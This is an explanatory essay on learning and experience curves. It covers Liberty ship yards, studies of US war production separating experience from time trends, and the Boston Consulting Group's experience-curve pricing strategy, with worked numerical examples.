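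Hours per ship fell less smoothly than a power law implies. At Yard B, they fell by a third between ships 101–110 and ships 131–140, while cumulative production rose by less than a third. If hours fell by 19 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production, that much extra experience should have cut them by about 7 per cent. Such an abrupt drop suggests new equipment or a new method.

The Bureau considered experience one of the most important influences on labour hours, but not decisive on its own. The yards with the lowest hours had room to put their prefabrication shops beside the ways. Some had cranes that could lift 80 tons, rather than the more usual 20, so they could build an entire deckhouse on land before laying the keel. Welding the whole hull also took less labour than riveting part of it, since rivets need thousands of accurately placed holes.

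### Rapping's production function

In 1965, Leonard Rapping tried to separate the effect of experience from the effects of labour and capital. His index of the hours needed to build a Liberty ship fell from 100 in December 1941 to 45 in December 1944, so output per hour rose by 122 per cent. He described this as about 40 per cent a year, apparently dividing the total by three. The compound rate is nearer 30 per cent, still far above the 2.4 per cent a year he gives for the whole American economy between 1909 and 1961.

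He used a production function, an equation that relates output to the inputs behind it:

y = A × e^(λt) × W^α × L^β × Y^γ

Here y is a yard's deliveries in a month, measured in tons of carrying capacity, A is a constant, W is the number of ways in operation, L is hours of labour, and Y is the yard's total deliveries so far. The term e^(λt) lets output rise with calendar time. The exponents α and β capture the effects of opening more ways and hiring more people. The exponent γ measures how much more a yard delivers from the same ways and hours as it gains experience.

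Rapping pooled the data from fifteen yards and fitted the equation in six versions. The mean value of γ was 0.23, so doubling cumulative production raises output from given inputs by 17 per cent (2^0.23 ≈ 1.17).

If we hold monthly output and the number of ways constant and solve for labour, we get Wright's law, with hours proportional to Y^(−γ/β). If β is close to 1, the learning exponent is about 0.23 and the learning rate about 15 per cent, much like the raw falls at the four big yards. Calendar time had no significant effect once experience was in the equation, which seemed to strongly support Wright's law over a simple time trend. Rapping's main findings held when Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple added labour turnover to the equation in 1990. They also used the yards to study forgetting.

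### What Calship bought

The weak point is W, the number of ways, which Rapping used to represent all of a yard's equipment because he had no figures for machinery. That number hardly changed during a yard's life. Rapping urged "extreme caution" in reading his results, but Thompson thinks later writers mostly ignored this advice.

Thompson found investment records in the National Archives for the California Shipbuilding Corporation, or Calship, a yard in Los Angeles that built 306 standard Liberty ships. The Maritime Commission first approved $9.1 million for fourteen ways and supporting facilities. In January 1942, after Calship had laid nineteen keels, the Commission approved another $2.8 million for prefabrication buildings and for electrical and automatic welding equipment. In June, after fifty keels, it added $1.9 million for larger cranes and more welding equipment. By the spring of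 1943 the Commission had authorised nearly $27 million in total, about three times the original sum. Rapping's measure of capital would have missed almost all of this growth.

The omission inflates the learning estimate in a predictable way. Suppose output really depends on capital K as well as experience, through K^κ × Y^γ, and that capital happens to grow along with cumulative production as Y^δ. Then

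K^κ × Y^γ = Y^(γ + κδ)

and a regression without K reports γ + κδ as the effect of experience. As an invented example, let γ be 0.10, κ 0.30 and δ 0.5. The regression gives 0.25. Experience seems to add 19 per cent to output per doubling when it really adds 7.

Capital and experience grew together at Calship. The logarithm of cumulative investment had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of cumulative output, but only 0.72 with calendar time. Cumulative output may have explained more than calendar time in Rapping's equation because it was the better proxy for equipment. When Thompson fitted the equation to Calship alone, the exponent on cumulative output was 0.30, and it was 0.34 when he used cumulative investment instead.

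Equipment and experience are hard to tell apart within one yard because either variable can so easily replace the other. The substitution shows that equipment could account for what Rapping credited to experience, but it doesn't rule out an effect of experience.

A defender of the learning explanation might also say that managers found out which equipment they lacked by building ships, so the investment was itself a result of experience. Vice Admiral Howard Vickery, the Commission's vice-chairman, told Congress that the extra spending often came from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted". Thompson replies that Calship's investments coincided with new orders. The yard won a contract for 109 more ships on 16 January 1942, the day the Commission approved the January investment, and a contract for 60 more on 16 June, the day it approved the June investment. The attack on Pearl Harbor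 and the losses to submarines led to the orders, which in turn led to the investment. This convincingly explains when Calship invested, but its choice of equipment could still have depended on what people had learned, there or in other yards.

Calship also laid its first keels while the yard was half built. Thompson argues that the early ships took so much labour because cranes and prefabrication shops were missing, and he dates the end of this phase to the twenty-first keel, in late January 1942. High hours on the first ships are weak evidence for this, since any learning curve starts high. The timing of the savings favours Thompson more clearly at the Bureau's Yard D, which matches Calship in its 306 ships and its record of 406,000 hours. Yard D's second ten ships took only 3 per cent fewer hours than its first ten, and its third ten took 24 per cent fewer than its second, whereas on Wright's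 curve the larger saving should have come first.

### Cracked hulls

Labor hours per ship can fall because the ships are built to a lower quality. On 16 January 1943 the tanker *Schenectady*, one day old, broke almost in two at a dock in Oregon in calm water. By June 1946, 103 Liberty vessels had suffered at least one class I fracture, a crack that sank the ship or put it in danger. Another 291 had suffered a class II fracture, a crack that could grow into a class I fracture. Few ships were lost this way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cites a 1944 congressional count of 5 losses from structural failure among 2,570 ships.

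Some of the bad welding was deliberate. Yards paid bonuses for fast work, and some welders filled grooves with unmelted electrodes and bits of iron, then covered the filler with a thin weld. The American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated safety inspections, added to the pressure in early 1942 when it wrote to the yards that finishing serviceable ships early mattered more than making them fully durable.

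To test the connection between speed and quality, Thompson looked at the 306 standard Calship ships, 63 of which later cracked. He used a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, and allowed for each ship's length of war service and for design changes that the Commission imposed in spring 1943. Ships that took fewer hours of direct labour to build were more likely to crack, even after he allowed for the date of keel laying. Before the design changes, the predicted chance of a fracture was close to zero for a ship that took 1.25 million hours and almost one in three for a ship that took 350,000. The changes cut the predicted chance for the 350,000-hour ship to about one in ten.

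Haste may not be the only reason for the lower quality. Automatic welding machines saved labour but, by some accounts, also weakened important joints, so the same equipment may have lowered both hours and quality. The design also changed somewhat. At Calship (Yard D), average hours per ship reached a low of 413,000 for ships 181 to 190 and had risen to 448,000 for ships 291 to 300. The stronger design may have added work, although the yard was also building tankers in 1943 and preparing for a new type of ship.

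The cracks distorted the curve much less than the new equipment did. Thompson assumed that a class I fracture took a ship out of service for two months and needed 150,000 hours of repair, and that a class II fracture took one month and 50,000 hours. With Calship's mix of fractures and Thompson's valuation of lost service, cracking added about 100,000 hours to a ship that took 450,000 hours to build. At a one-in-three chance of cracking, the expected addition is about 33,000 hours, or 7 per cent of the hours spent building the ship. By comparison, Calship's first Liberty ship had taken nearly 1.3 million hours more to build than this one. Thompson also found the contribution of quality quite small, and wide changes in his assumed repair costs did not alter this.

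### How much is left for learning

Bigger cranes and careless welding can both lower a curve of labour hours without anyone learning, as tooling could in Wright's airplane factories. Between Calship's first Liberty ship and its last, labour hours fell by 73 per cent but cost fell by only 29 per cent. The first ship took 1.73 million hours and cost $3.8 million, while the last took 475,000 hours and cost $2.7 million. Wages and the price of materials also affected the cost, but the curve for hours would have been a very poor guide to what the Commission would save.

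Thompson overstated his case in 1997 when he concluded that, after allowing for capital, its rate of use, quality and the size of the workforce, almost nothing remained for learning to explain. He left out the first twenty ships and attributed all the improvement across them to the unfinished yard, although the workers presumably learned something while building them. He also had to infer how much equipment was in place from the dates of approval and an assumed building rate of $1 million a month, and he admits to "some creative guesswork". In the version he published in 2001, he gives learning a larger role. Rapping's 15 per cent is best read as an upper estimate, with a good part of it due to equipment.

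### Learning from other yards and other ships

Yards learned partly from one another. Frederic Lane, the historian of the programme, described Vickery going from yard to yard and telling each what the others did better. In *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, Thornton and Thompson (2001) used a new data set on wartime shipbuilding to study such spillovers. They concluded that spillovers explain a good part of the rise in productivity, perhaps more than ordinary learning by doing. Yet the spillovers between yards were small by the usual measure, Spence's theta, which is the weight given to another producer's experience relative to one's own.

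Both findings can be true because each yard had many others to learn from. Suppose a yard learns only a tenth as much from a ship built elsewhere as from one of its own, and sixteen yards have each built 100 ships. Each yard then has 100 ships' worth of experience from its own work and 150 from the other fifteen yards. The government, which is paying for all sixteen yards, gains a good deal from what one yard's ships add to the others' experience, even though no single rival gains much.

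Experience may also have carried over from one type of ship to the next. The Victory ship, which yards began to deliver in 1944, was faster and more complicated than the Liberty, but the first sixteen of one cargo version took an average of 668,000 labor hours each, less than the average for the first 769 Liberty ships from ten yards. Several yards had switched from Liberty ships, so they already had experienced workers, cranes and welding shops. At Calship, the Commission had also approved another $4.7 million in April 1943, mainly to prepare the yard for the new ship.

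## American war production as a test of cause and effect

Liberty ship yards bought cranes and welding machines while they were gaining experience, so it is hard to tell whether the equipment or the experience saved the labour. Two other problems affect almost every learning curve, even in a factory that never buys a new machine. Falling costs may cause production to grow, and in a steadily growing industry cumulative production tracks time so closely that the effect of experience is hard to separate from that of other changes over time.

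### Production that grows because costs fall

The newsletter essay *How useful are learning curves, really?*, from What's New Under the Sun, describes an invented solar industry in which nobody learns anything from producing. Costs fall by 20 per cent every two years for an outside reason, such as research, and each 20 per cent price cut doubles demand. By 1976 the industry has made 0.4 megawatts of panels, 0.2 of them in the latest two years. It makes 0.4 megawatts over the next two years, which brings the total to 0.8, and 0.8 over the two years after that, which brings it to 1.6. Cumulative production doubles whenever cost falls by 20 per cent, so a log-log plot of the two is a perfectly straight line with a learning rate of 20 per cent.

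Real costs do not fall this smoothly, and their irregularities can also produce a false learning effect. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, describe Thompson's simulation, in which cost depended only on time and on random disturbances that persisted from one period to the next, and buyers responded to price. Standard regressions on the simulated data showed an effect of experience, although Thompson had not included one.

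This result arises partly because cost disturbances persist. A run of unusually low costs attracts extra buyers, so cumulative production is higher than usual while cost is still lower than usual. Allowing for a steady time trend would not remove the link, because these disturbances are departures from the trend. In the article that contains the simulation, Thompson accepts that unit cost falls with cumulative output in a great many industries, but he objects that economists and consultants turned this regularity into a theory of how organisations learn without enough direct evidence.

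### Experience as a calendar

An investigator who suspects a time trend can include both calendar time and cumulative production in the equation and estimate the effect of each. This works only if the two sometimes move differently. If they almost always move together, they are collinear. Collinearity does not bias the estimates, but it makes them so imprecise that a small change of method can alter them drastically.

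Cumulative production grows more steadily than production itself, because adding up output smooths out its fluctuations. Between January 1942 and January 1944, the output of equipment for the US Army Air Forces grew by an average of about 6.8 per cent a month, and the growth rate typically deviated from that average by 4.7 percentage points. The growth rate of cumulative output typically deviated from its own average by only about 0.6 percentage points. With so little variation, a regression can barely distinguish the effect of experience from the effect of time.

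In *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014), the economist William Nordhaus criticised the use of learning curves in models of energy and climate policy. He estimated learning exponents with and without a time trend. Many fell far outside the plausible range of 0 to 0.5, and adding the trend changed some of them more than tenfold. The collinearity between experience and time matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to pay for more production. It matters less for forecasting, because the two usually predict much the same cost.

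### Nordhaus's model

Nordhaus also worked out what the slope of an ordinary learning curve measures when experience, time and buyers all play a part. Suppose that unit cost is

c = c0 × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

where c0 is a constant, Z is cumulative production, b is the true learning exponent and a is the rate at which cost would fall even if production stopped. Let p be the yearly rate at which cost falls and g the yearly growth of cumulative production. Taking logarithms and comparing one year with the next gives

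p = a + bg

Demand, which equals output, is

Q = D0 × c^(−ε) × e^(dt)

where D0 is another constant. The price equals the unit cost. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent, and d is the rate at which demand would grow at an unchanged price, for instance because incomes rise. Output therefore grows at the rate εp + d. If output has grown at a steady rate for a long time, cumulative production grows at that same rate, so

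g = εp + d

Each equation now contains the unknown from the other. Putting the second into the first gives p = a + b(εp + d), and solving for p and then for g gives

p = (a + bd) / (1 − bε)

g = (aε + d) / (1 − bε)

These solutions require bε to be less than 1. Otherwise every price cut would bring in enough extra sales to cause another cut at least as large, and growth would never settle at a steady rate.

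The slope of the log-log plot, with its sign reversed, is the fall in log cost divided by the rise in log cumulative production:

p / g = (a + bd) / (aε + d)

An investigator who fits Wright's law to this industry will report that number as the learning exponent. If a = 0.02, b = 0.2, d = 0.05 and ε = 1, cost falls by 3.75 per cent a year and output grows by 8.75 per cent. The fitted exponent is then 0.03 / 0.07, or about 0.43, which corresponds to a learning rate of 26 per cent, although the true rate is 13 per cent. A government that relied on the fitted rate and doubled cumulative production with a large order would get about half the saving it expected.

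Subtracting b from the fitted exponent gives the size of the error:

a(1 − bε) / (aε + d)

The error is zero when a is zero, so in this model buyers' response to price does not bias the estimate as long as experience is the only thing lowering cost. If anything else is lowering cost and demand is growing, the ordinary curve overstates learning. With b set to zero, meaning that the industry learns nothing, and the other numbers unchanged, the fitted exponent is 0.29, which implies a learning rate of 18 per cent.

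If buyers ignore price, so that ε is zero, the error is a/d and the fitted exponent in the example rises to 0.6. A clean test therefore needs more than orders that don't depend on price. The growth rate of output also has to vary, so that an investigator can estimate the time trend separately.

### Orders that put speed before price

What's New Under the Sun describes an ideal experiment in which researchers would pick technologies at random, raise their production enormously and later cut it to very little. Nobody has run this experiment, but American production in the Second World War roughly approximated it. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. Output then levelled off in 1943 and 1944 and fell in 1945.

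Price had little influence on the total. In 1940 there were twelve criteria for placing contracts, including price. By March 1942 the War Production Board, which coordinated the effort, had three: speed of delivery, saving the best facilities for the products that were hardest to make, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. According to a War Department review in 1943, "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

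Ford's M-20 armoured car shows how the fall in orders helps separate the effect of cumulative production from that of the rate of output. Ford began making the car in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Output dropped sharply by the spring of 1944 and never returned to its peak. But labour hours per car kept falling almost continuously, and they lie close to a straight line when plotted against cumulative production on log-log paper. If the rate of output had been the main influence, hours should have risen in 1944.

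The M-20 is weaker evidence against a time trend, because the number of cars built rose as time passed. It also differs from the B-17 at Boeing's Seattle plant, where Mishina rejected cumulative output as the source of the savings. Lafond and colleagues report that Mishina's result does not hold across their much larger collection of products.

The war was a less reliable test for individual firms. An efficient supplier could hope for further orders, and the services may have favoured the cheaper of two airplanes that could do the same job. Many contracts also reimbursed a firm's costs or let the government renegotiate the price afterwards, so the firm had little reason to economise. Costs might have fallen faster under ordinary commercial contracts.

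### Three sets of wartime costs

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer published the final version of their study as *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022). It uses three sets of data:

- 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit. Of these, 124 are for aircraft, usually one model at one plant, and five are for ships. The other 23 come from Ford's archives and cover products from jeeps to tank engines.
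- Unit costs for 523 military products at an early and a late date, in many cases August 1942 and August 1945. Greenwald found these costs in a formerly classified handbook in the National Archives.
- Ten indices of contract prices for the War Department and its branches, from January 1942 to August 1945.

For the labour hours and contract prices, Lafond and colleagues related each month's change in log cost to that month's change in log cumulative production, plus a constant. The constant is the expected change in log cost in a month when cumulative production does not grow, so it measures the time trend. The 523 products have only two observations each, so their comparison relies on differences between products in how much cumulative production grew and how much time passed between the two dates.

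| Data | Average fall in cost per month | Learning exponent (b) | Learning rate | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 6.6% | 0.217 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of products | 0.8% | 0.055 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 0.106 | 7% | 54% |

The shares come from average monthly rates of change. In the labour data, cumulative production grew by about 20 per cent a month on average. Multiplying that by 0.217 gives 4.4 percentage points of the 6.6 per cent monthly fall in hours, and the time trend accounts for the remaining 2.2 points.

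Leaving out the time trend raises the exponent to 0.253 for labour hours, 0.098 for unit costs and 0.189 for contract prices. This overstates learning by about a sixth in the labour data and by almost four-fifths in the other two. Nordhaus's model predicts an error in this direction for an industry where something besides experience is lowering costs.

Labour hours fell much faster than costs, partly because most of the labour series are for aircraft production, which improved unusually quickly. New machinery may also have saved labour without saving as much money, as it did at Calship. The cost figures are more relevant to a government that wants to know how a larger order will affect the price, and they imply much slower learning than Wright's 20 per cent.

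"Time" covers whatever lowered costs at the same rate for every product, however many units each factory had made. The time trend in the labour data is about 23 per cent a year. General scientific progress cannot plausibly have been that fast, so the trend probably includes new equipment and methods that spread throughout war industry. "Experience" is also a mixture, and may include savings from tools a firm bought to fill a large order. Lafond and colleagues accept this and do not claim to have isolated learning by doing.

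### How firm the split is

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* concludes that experience and time mattered in "roughly similar proportions". It also describes the correlation between production, cumulative production and time as weak, which understates it. In the working paper, the correlation between experience and time is 0.59 for the 523 products, 0.81 for labour hours and 0.86 for contract prices. The two are still easier to separate here than in the chemical industry, where an earlier study found correlations above 0.9.

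The labour estimates depend heavily on how the equation treats time. When Lafond and colleagues fitted the levels of hours rather than their monthly changes, the exponent rose to 0.304 and the time trend shrank to 0.4 per cent a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they kept monthly changes but used the previous month's experience instead of the current month's, the exponent halved to 0.109 and the trend grew to 3.6 per cent. Hours fell by an average of 6.6 per cent a month, so the share due to time would be less than a tenth in the first version and more than half in the second.

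One possible reason for the drop to 0.109 is that greater efficiency can raise output within the same month. Factories had more orders than they could fill, so a plant that found a way to save labour could deliver more immediately. Its hours per unit would fall as its cumulative production rose faster, even if experience had contributed nothing. Mishina's measure of peak output at Boeing has the same problem. Lafond and colleagues argue that full factories made the war a better test, because the government could not simply choose the cheapest supplier. That may be true of the orders, but the timing of deliveries still depended on efficiency.

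Lafond and colleagues tried to deal with this by using the previous month's experience as an instrument, a variable that helps predict current experience but should otherwise be unrelated to this month's random changes in cost. The exponent was then 0.219, almost exactly the original figure. This is reassuring only if good and bad spells at a plant do not last from one month to the next, and lasting disturbances caused the trouble in Thompson's simulation.

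The contract prices provide the weakest evidence of the three data sets. Once the equation includes a time trend, the exponent of 0.106 just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. When Lafond and colleagues allowed each branch of the War Department its own trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out 0.106. They had also excluded the Quartermaster branch, which bought clothing and other common goods, because its prices rose while those of the other branches fell. This exclusion makes war procurement look more consistent than it was.

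The results also depend on how much experience firms had before the war. American factories built about 300,000 airplanes during the war and about 60,000 before it, so Lafond and colleagues credited each aircraft model in the product data with prior experience equal to roughly a fifth of its wartime output. For the P-61 Black Widow, a fighter with a wartime output of 680, they added about 136 hypothetical earlier planes. Halving or doubling these estimates for every model would not change the main conclusion. But if prior experience was a twentieth of what they assumed, time would explain the whole fall in contract prices. They did not make this adjustment for prior experience in their main labour estimates.

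Experience may also fade. The labour data fit slightly better if a factory is assumed to lose 9 per cent of its accumulated experience every month, which leaves about a third after a year. The share of the fall due to time then rises from 33 to 46 per cent. Adjusting for wartime inflation or adding the current rate of output changes the results little. The rate of output has almost no effect of its own in any of the three data sets.

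Experience keeps a substantial effect on labour hours in most versions of the equation, so it is hard to attribute the whole fall in hours to time. These checks do not establish precisely how much of the fall is due to experience and how much to time. The effect of experience on unit costs is small but fairly steady, and its effect on contract prices remains uncertain.

### Airplane orders that followed strategy

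Ilzetzki found direct signs that productive aircraft plants attracted more work. His records cover 61 plants and 83 models, in 204 combinations he calls production lines. After adjusting for lasting differences between lines and for conditions that affected all lines in a given month, he found that lines with more accumulated experience had already been more productive during the preceding year. In the following months their relative productivity, if anything, declined, whereas learning by doing should have raised it. Because aircraft make up most of the 152 labour series, the 14 per cent learning rate may partly reflect this reverse causation.

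Ilzetzki divided aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and trainers, to isolate the shifts in demand that came from strategy. He predicted the demand for each production line's airplanes from the monthly output of all the other lines making the same type. The military might prefer one fighter plant to another because it was efficient, but the choice between fighters and bombers depended on the war.

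For instance, in August 1943 the Army Air Forces sent 376 bombers to Schweinfurt in Germany, beyond the range of their fighter escorts, and lost 60. The losses convinced commanders that bombers needed escorts all the way to the target. An American fighter plant could then receive larger orders for reasons unrelated to its performance.

With this method, 1 per cent more demand raised output per hour by about a third of a per cent within a year. The gains were 60 to 100 per cent larger in plants that were short of capacity at the start. Ilzetzki measured this shortage in several ways, including how fully a plant used its shifts, how many hours a week its employees worked and how scarce labour was in the area. He calls the pattern "learning by necessity". A plant with idle machines can meet a larger order by running them longer, but a plant already at full capacity has to find a better way to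 build airplanes.

Plants near capacity moved about 10 per cent of their production hours to feeder plants in the six months after a rise in demand, while less strained plants outsourced no more than before. Running the same machines for longer cannot explain the industry's progress, because the typical plant used 52 per cent of its possible machine hours at the end of 1942, and that figure fell quickly in 1943 while productivity surged.

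These results are better evidence than an ordinary learning curve that orders can make factories more efficient. They give less support to Wright's law, which predicts the same saving from a doubling of cumulative production whether a factory has spare capacity or is struggling to meet demand. If Ilzetzki is right, a subsidy that keeps an underused plant running will improve efficiency less than ordering the same number of units from a plant already near its limit.

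Ilzetzki also could not determine whether cumulative production caused the gain. His equation controls for output in earlier months, so an unexpected rise in this month's output is almost the same as an unexpected rise in the cumulative total. The gain could therefore come from scale as well as from learning, and his estimates become too imprecise after about a year to tell whether it lasted.

### Differences between products

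A single exponent for all war production hides very large differences between products. Lafond and colleagues estimated separate exponents for the 118 labour series with at least ten months of data. Some products improved much faster than average with experience, while others improved little or not at all. Some of this spread is statistical noise, because many of the series are short, but some is probably real. Management may be one reason, since Searle's figures for wartime shipbuilding differed more between yards than between types of ship built in the same yard.

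The estimates for single products also remain sensitive to the time trend. In the published appendix, the correlation between exponents estimated with a trend and those estimated without one is only 0.37, and it falls to 0.16 after a correction for prior experience. Lafond and colleagues consider the estimates fairly stable, which they are compared with Nordhaus's. Among the contract prices, adding a trend reverses the sign of the experience effect for medical and chemical supplies. Pooling many products gives a usable average, but not a reliable learning rate for any single product.

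Lafond and colleagues advise governments to check that a product's cost has fallen with experience in the past before they pay to increase its production. This advice is sensible but hard to apply, because the peacetime record is usually an ordinary learning curve from a growing market, with the same ambiguities about cause and effect that made the war worth studying.

The wartime products also had unusually stable designs. The Army Air Forces and the War Production Board agreed to buy standard models, and separate centres modified the finished airplanes and fitted weapons that changed more often. Because factories kept building nearly the same airplane, labour hours are easier to compare from month to month. The stable designs also limit how far the results apply. Lafond and colleagues warn that many experience curves in current policy debates cover a succession of designs, whereas their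 wartime estimates mostly describe factories making one design more cheaply.

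## Ford's Model T and the experience curve as business strategy

After the war, aircraft companies kept using Wright's law to forecast costs, schedule work and negotiate contracts. Most other manufacturers planned as if a product would always take the same labour. In *Profit from the Learning Curve*, published in the *Harvard Business Review*, Winfred Hirschmann (1964) argued that this assumption was costing them money. He wrote that labour hours fell so quickly in aircraft factories that managers could hardly miss the improvement, but that inflation could hide slower improvement elsewhere.

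Hirschmann expected hours to fall fastest where people, rather than machines, set the pace of the work. Assembly made up about three-quarters of the direct labour on an airframe, and the usual progress ratio was 80 per cent. The ratio was about 85 per cent where assembly made up half of the labour, and about 90 per cent where it made up a quarter. By this reasoning, oil refining should improve slowly, because its heavy equipment is largely automatic. Hirschmann plotted the days that one catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, needed to process 100,000 barrels against the total it had already processed. The progress ratio was about 90 per cent. He thought operators learn to use the safety margins in a design, while engineers remove one bottleneck after another.

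Hirschmann's figures for building such units are much weaker evidence. By 1955 a company could build a unit with the capacity of the 1942 original for a third of the inflation-adjusted cost and with a third of the steel. Hirschmann drew an 80 per cent curve through these two points, but two points cannot test a curve, and a plant that needed only a third of the steel had a different design. He recognised that better designs had saved far more than better construction tools, but he counted both as learning. Wright had treated a redesign as an interruption, so counting it as learning changed the law more than applying it to oil instead of aircraft did.

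Hirschmann also admitted that output alone was not enough to keep costs falling. At one aircraft subcontractor, costs fell and then levelled off, which satisfied the managers. Costs fell again only after the customer sent a team to show the firm how to cut them. If that is typical, a forecast based on cumulative production depends partly on a guess about how hard managers will keep trying to cut costs.

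### From labour hours to full cost and price

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy founded by Bruce Henderson in 1963, used the curve to advise companies on competition. In *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, Henderson recalls a client that had cut its costs for years but barely survived, because its larger competitors were further down the same curve. Another study found that the costs of colour and monochrome television parts fell at very different rates, although the same workers made both in the same factory. Wright's law could explain this if cumulative output of the two kinds was doubling at different speeds.

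In 1966 BCG compared semiconductor prices with the industry's cumulative output. Some prices fell, after inflation, by about 25 per cent with each doubling of that output. BCG called this the experience curve, to distinguish it from the learning curve for labour. The experience curve included every cost of getting a product to the customer, from research to advertising. Henderson soon put the usual fall in these costs at 20 to 30 per cent per doubling.

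Robinson (1982), in *Experience curves as a planning tool*, points out that the rule strictly applies only to value added, the part of a firm's costs that it does not pay to suppliers. Total cost falls more slowly when bought parts hardly get cheaper, as with the raw material in Wright's airplanes. Including research among the costs also raises the possibility that research lowers the other costs regardless of output, as economists later found at a chemical maker.

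Henderson conceded that nobody had adequately explained why the curve occurred. Yet he considered it so universal that its absence was "almost a warning of mismanagement or misunderstanding". That makes the claim very hard to test, since a consultant can blame the managers whenever a product's cost fails to fall.

Academic studies of industrial learning had meanwhile multiplied. Louis Yelle surveyed them in *The Learning Curve* (1979), whose bibliography included Alchian's work on airframes, planning methods for new-product start-ups and an early warning about the curve's limits. Strategos, a consultancy, reports that the business economist Pankaj Ghemawat compiled 97 studies, in which progress ratios ranged from 60 to 90 per cent. The average was about 85 per cent, which means a learning rate of about 15 per cent, well below Henderson's range.

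### Buying experience with a low price

BCG argued that the firm with the largest market share adds the most to its cumulative output, so its costs should fall fastest. It can then charge less than its rivals can afford to, which brings in more customers and increases its lead. BCG concluded that a firm entering a growing market should be willing to sell below cost at first.

Suppose two firms, Alpha and Beta, make the same product on an 80 per cent curve. Each has made 100,000 units, and the next one would cost either of them $10. Buyers will take 400,000 units over the coming year at $8 each. Alpha sets that price and builds enough capacity to make 300,000 units. Beta matches the price but doesn't want to expand at a loss, so it makes only 100,000.

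By the end of the year Alpha has made 400,000 units in total. That is two doublings, so its unit cost is $10 × 0.8² = $6.40. Beta has made 200,000, and its unit cost is $8. To find what the year cost each firm, we add up the cost of every unit along the curve. Going from 100,000 units to N units costs about

$1,000,000 × [(N / 100,000)^0.678 − 1] / 0.678

For Alpha this comes to $2.30 million, against sales of $2.40 million. Leaving aside the cost of the new factory, Alpha loses about $85,000 on its first 100,000 units but earns enough on the rest to finish about $100,000 ahead. Beta makes only 100,000 units, so it ends with a loss of about $85,000. Alpha can now cut the price to $7 and still earn 60 cents a unit, while Beta would lose a dollar on each.

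Alpha can also waste this lead. If it keeps the price at $8 to enjoy its margin, Beta can afford to expand. If Beta makes 400,000 of the next 600,000 units, both firms will have made 600,000 in total and their costs will be equal. Henderson warned in the instalment on price stability of *The Experience Curve—Reviewed* (BCG Perspectives, 1974) that a leader that lets its margin widen attracts competitors who grow faster and eventually overtake it.

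Some of BCG's best evidence came from antitrust litigation that made public the costs of three manufacturers of steam turbine generators. General Electric, the largest, had the lowest cost per megawatt, followed by Westinghouse and then Allis-Chalmers. These figures were actual costs rather than prices, and BCG could rarely get actual costs for competing firms. But Robinson reports that the three firms' market shares had stayed stable, so the firm with the most cumulative output also produced the most each year, and economies of scale would put the three in the same order.

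### Leaks, margins and rivals with the same plan

Alpha's advantage depends on Beta learning nothing from Alpha. Suppose instead that each firm gains half as much experience from a unit the other makes during the year as from a unit of its own. Beta then finishes with the equivalent of 350,000 units and Alpha with 450,000. Their unit costs are $6.68 and $6.16, so the gap shrinks from $1.60 to 52 cents. If each firm learns as much from the other's units as from its own, the gap disappears, but Alpha has still paid for the larger factory.

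According to StrategyU's *The experience curve*, Michael Porter, a Harvard scholar of competition, noted that rivals can catch up with the leader by copying its product, hiring its employees, or buying the latest machines and advice from outside suppliers. Economists later measured this spread of know-how among chip makers. On a petrochemical project in the late 1960s, BCG itself found that bigger plants were the main reason for lower costs, so a newcomer could catch up by building a plant of the same size.

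The plan is also sensitive to the learning rate. With an 85 per cent curve, the average in Ghemawat's compilation, Alpha would lose about $70,000 at the $8 price instead of making a profit of $100,000. It would still end the year with the lower cost, but it would need longer to recover what it had spent to reach that cost.

BCG often used prices because it could not obtain competitors' costs. A product might cost $100 to make and sell for $120. After three doublings on an 80 per cent curve it costs $51.20, but the leader still charges $120. Then a rival enters, and by the end of the fourth doubling competition has pushed the price down to $49.15, which is again 20 per cent above cost. An analyst who plotted prices would find no learning in the first three doublings and a 59 per cent fall in the fourth, although costs fell by 20 per cent in each.

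Henderson knew about this two-stage pattern and found it in the prices of gas ranges and the plastic PVC. He argued that price must roughly follow cost in the long run, since otherwise margins would grow forever or turn negative. That argument is reasonable over many doublings, and in the example price and cost do fall by the same proportion over all four doublings, but it doesn't justify estimating a learning rate from a few years of prices.

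Companies sometimes deliberately set prices to follow the curve. Morris Chang, who ran the integrated-circuit business at Texas Instruments, recalled that the company worked out "learning curve pricing" with BCG and cut prices every quarter, even when customers did not demand it. Michel Baudin (2014), in *Learning and Experience Curves in Manufacturing*, describes a Japanese customer that gave his employer a price schedule for about 10,000 special chips before the firm had made them. When Baudin plotted the prices against cumulative volume on log-log paper, they lay on a straight line.

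The most expensive mistake is to assume that rivals will hold back. Suppose Beta also builds capacity for 300,000 units, so that the two firms can make 600,000 units for a market of 400,000. If they split the sales equally, each ends the year with a cumulative output of 300,000 units and a unit cost of $7.02. Neither has an advantage, each has lost about $30,000 on the year's sales, and a third of each new factory is idle.

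Something like this happened in titanium dioxide, a white pigment. In 1972 Du Pont decided to invest $410 million over seven years to get ahead of its competitors. By 1979, according to a summary of an article by Ghemawat that StrategyU quotes, the industry was using 64 per cent of its capacity instead of 88, and Du Pont's return on sales had fallen to half of its initial 7.5 per cent. The price of pocket calculators fell from $150 to under $10 in four years. Bowmar, which assembled calculators around a Texas Instruments chip, matched Texas Instruments' prices and filed for bankruptcy protection.

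The strategy did sometimes work. The toolmaker Black & Decker priced its Workmate bench for the costs it expected to reach at high volume. Its rival Stanley estimated the cost of making a similar bench, concluded that Black & Decker could not be making money, and stayed out of the market. Stanley's mistake was as important to this success as Black & Decker's learning. In *A Behavioral Analysis of Learning Curve Strategy*, Sterman, the economist Rebecca Henderson and colleagues (1995) note that earlier theoretical support for aggressive expansion assumed rational firms and markets where supply always equals demand. Du Pont's idle capacity is a good reason to doubt that supply always equals demand.

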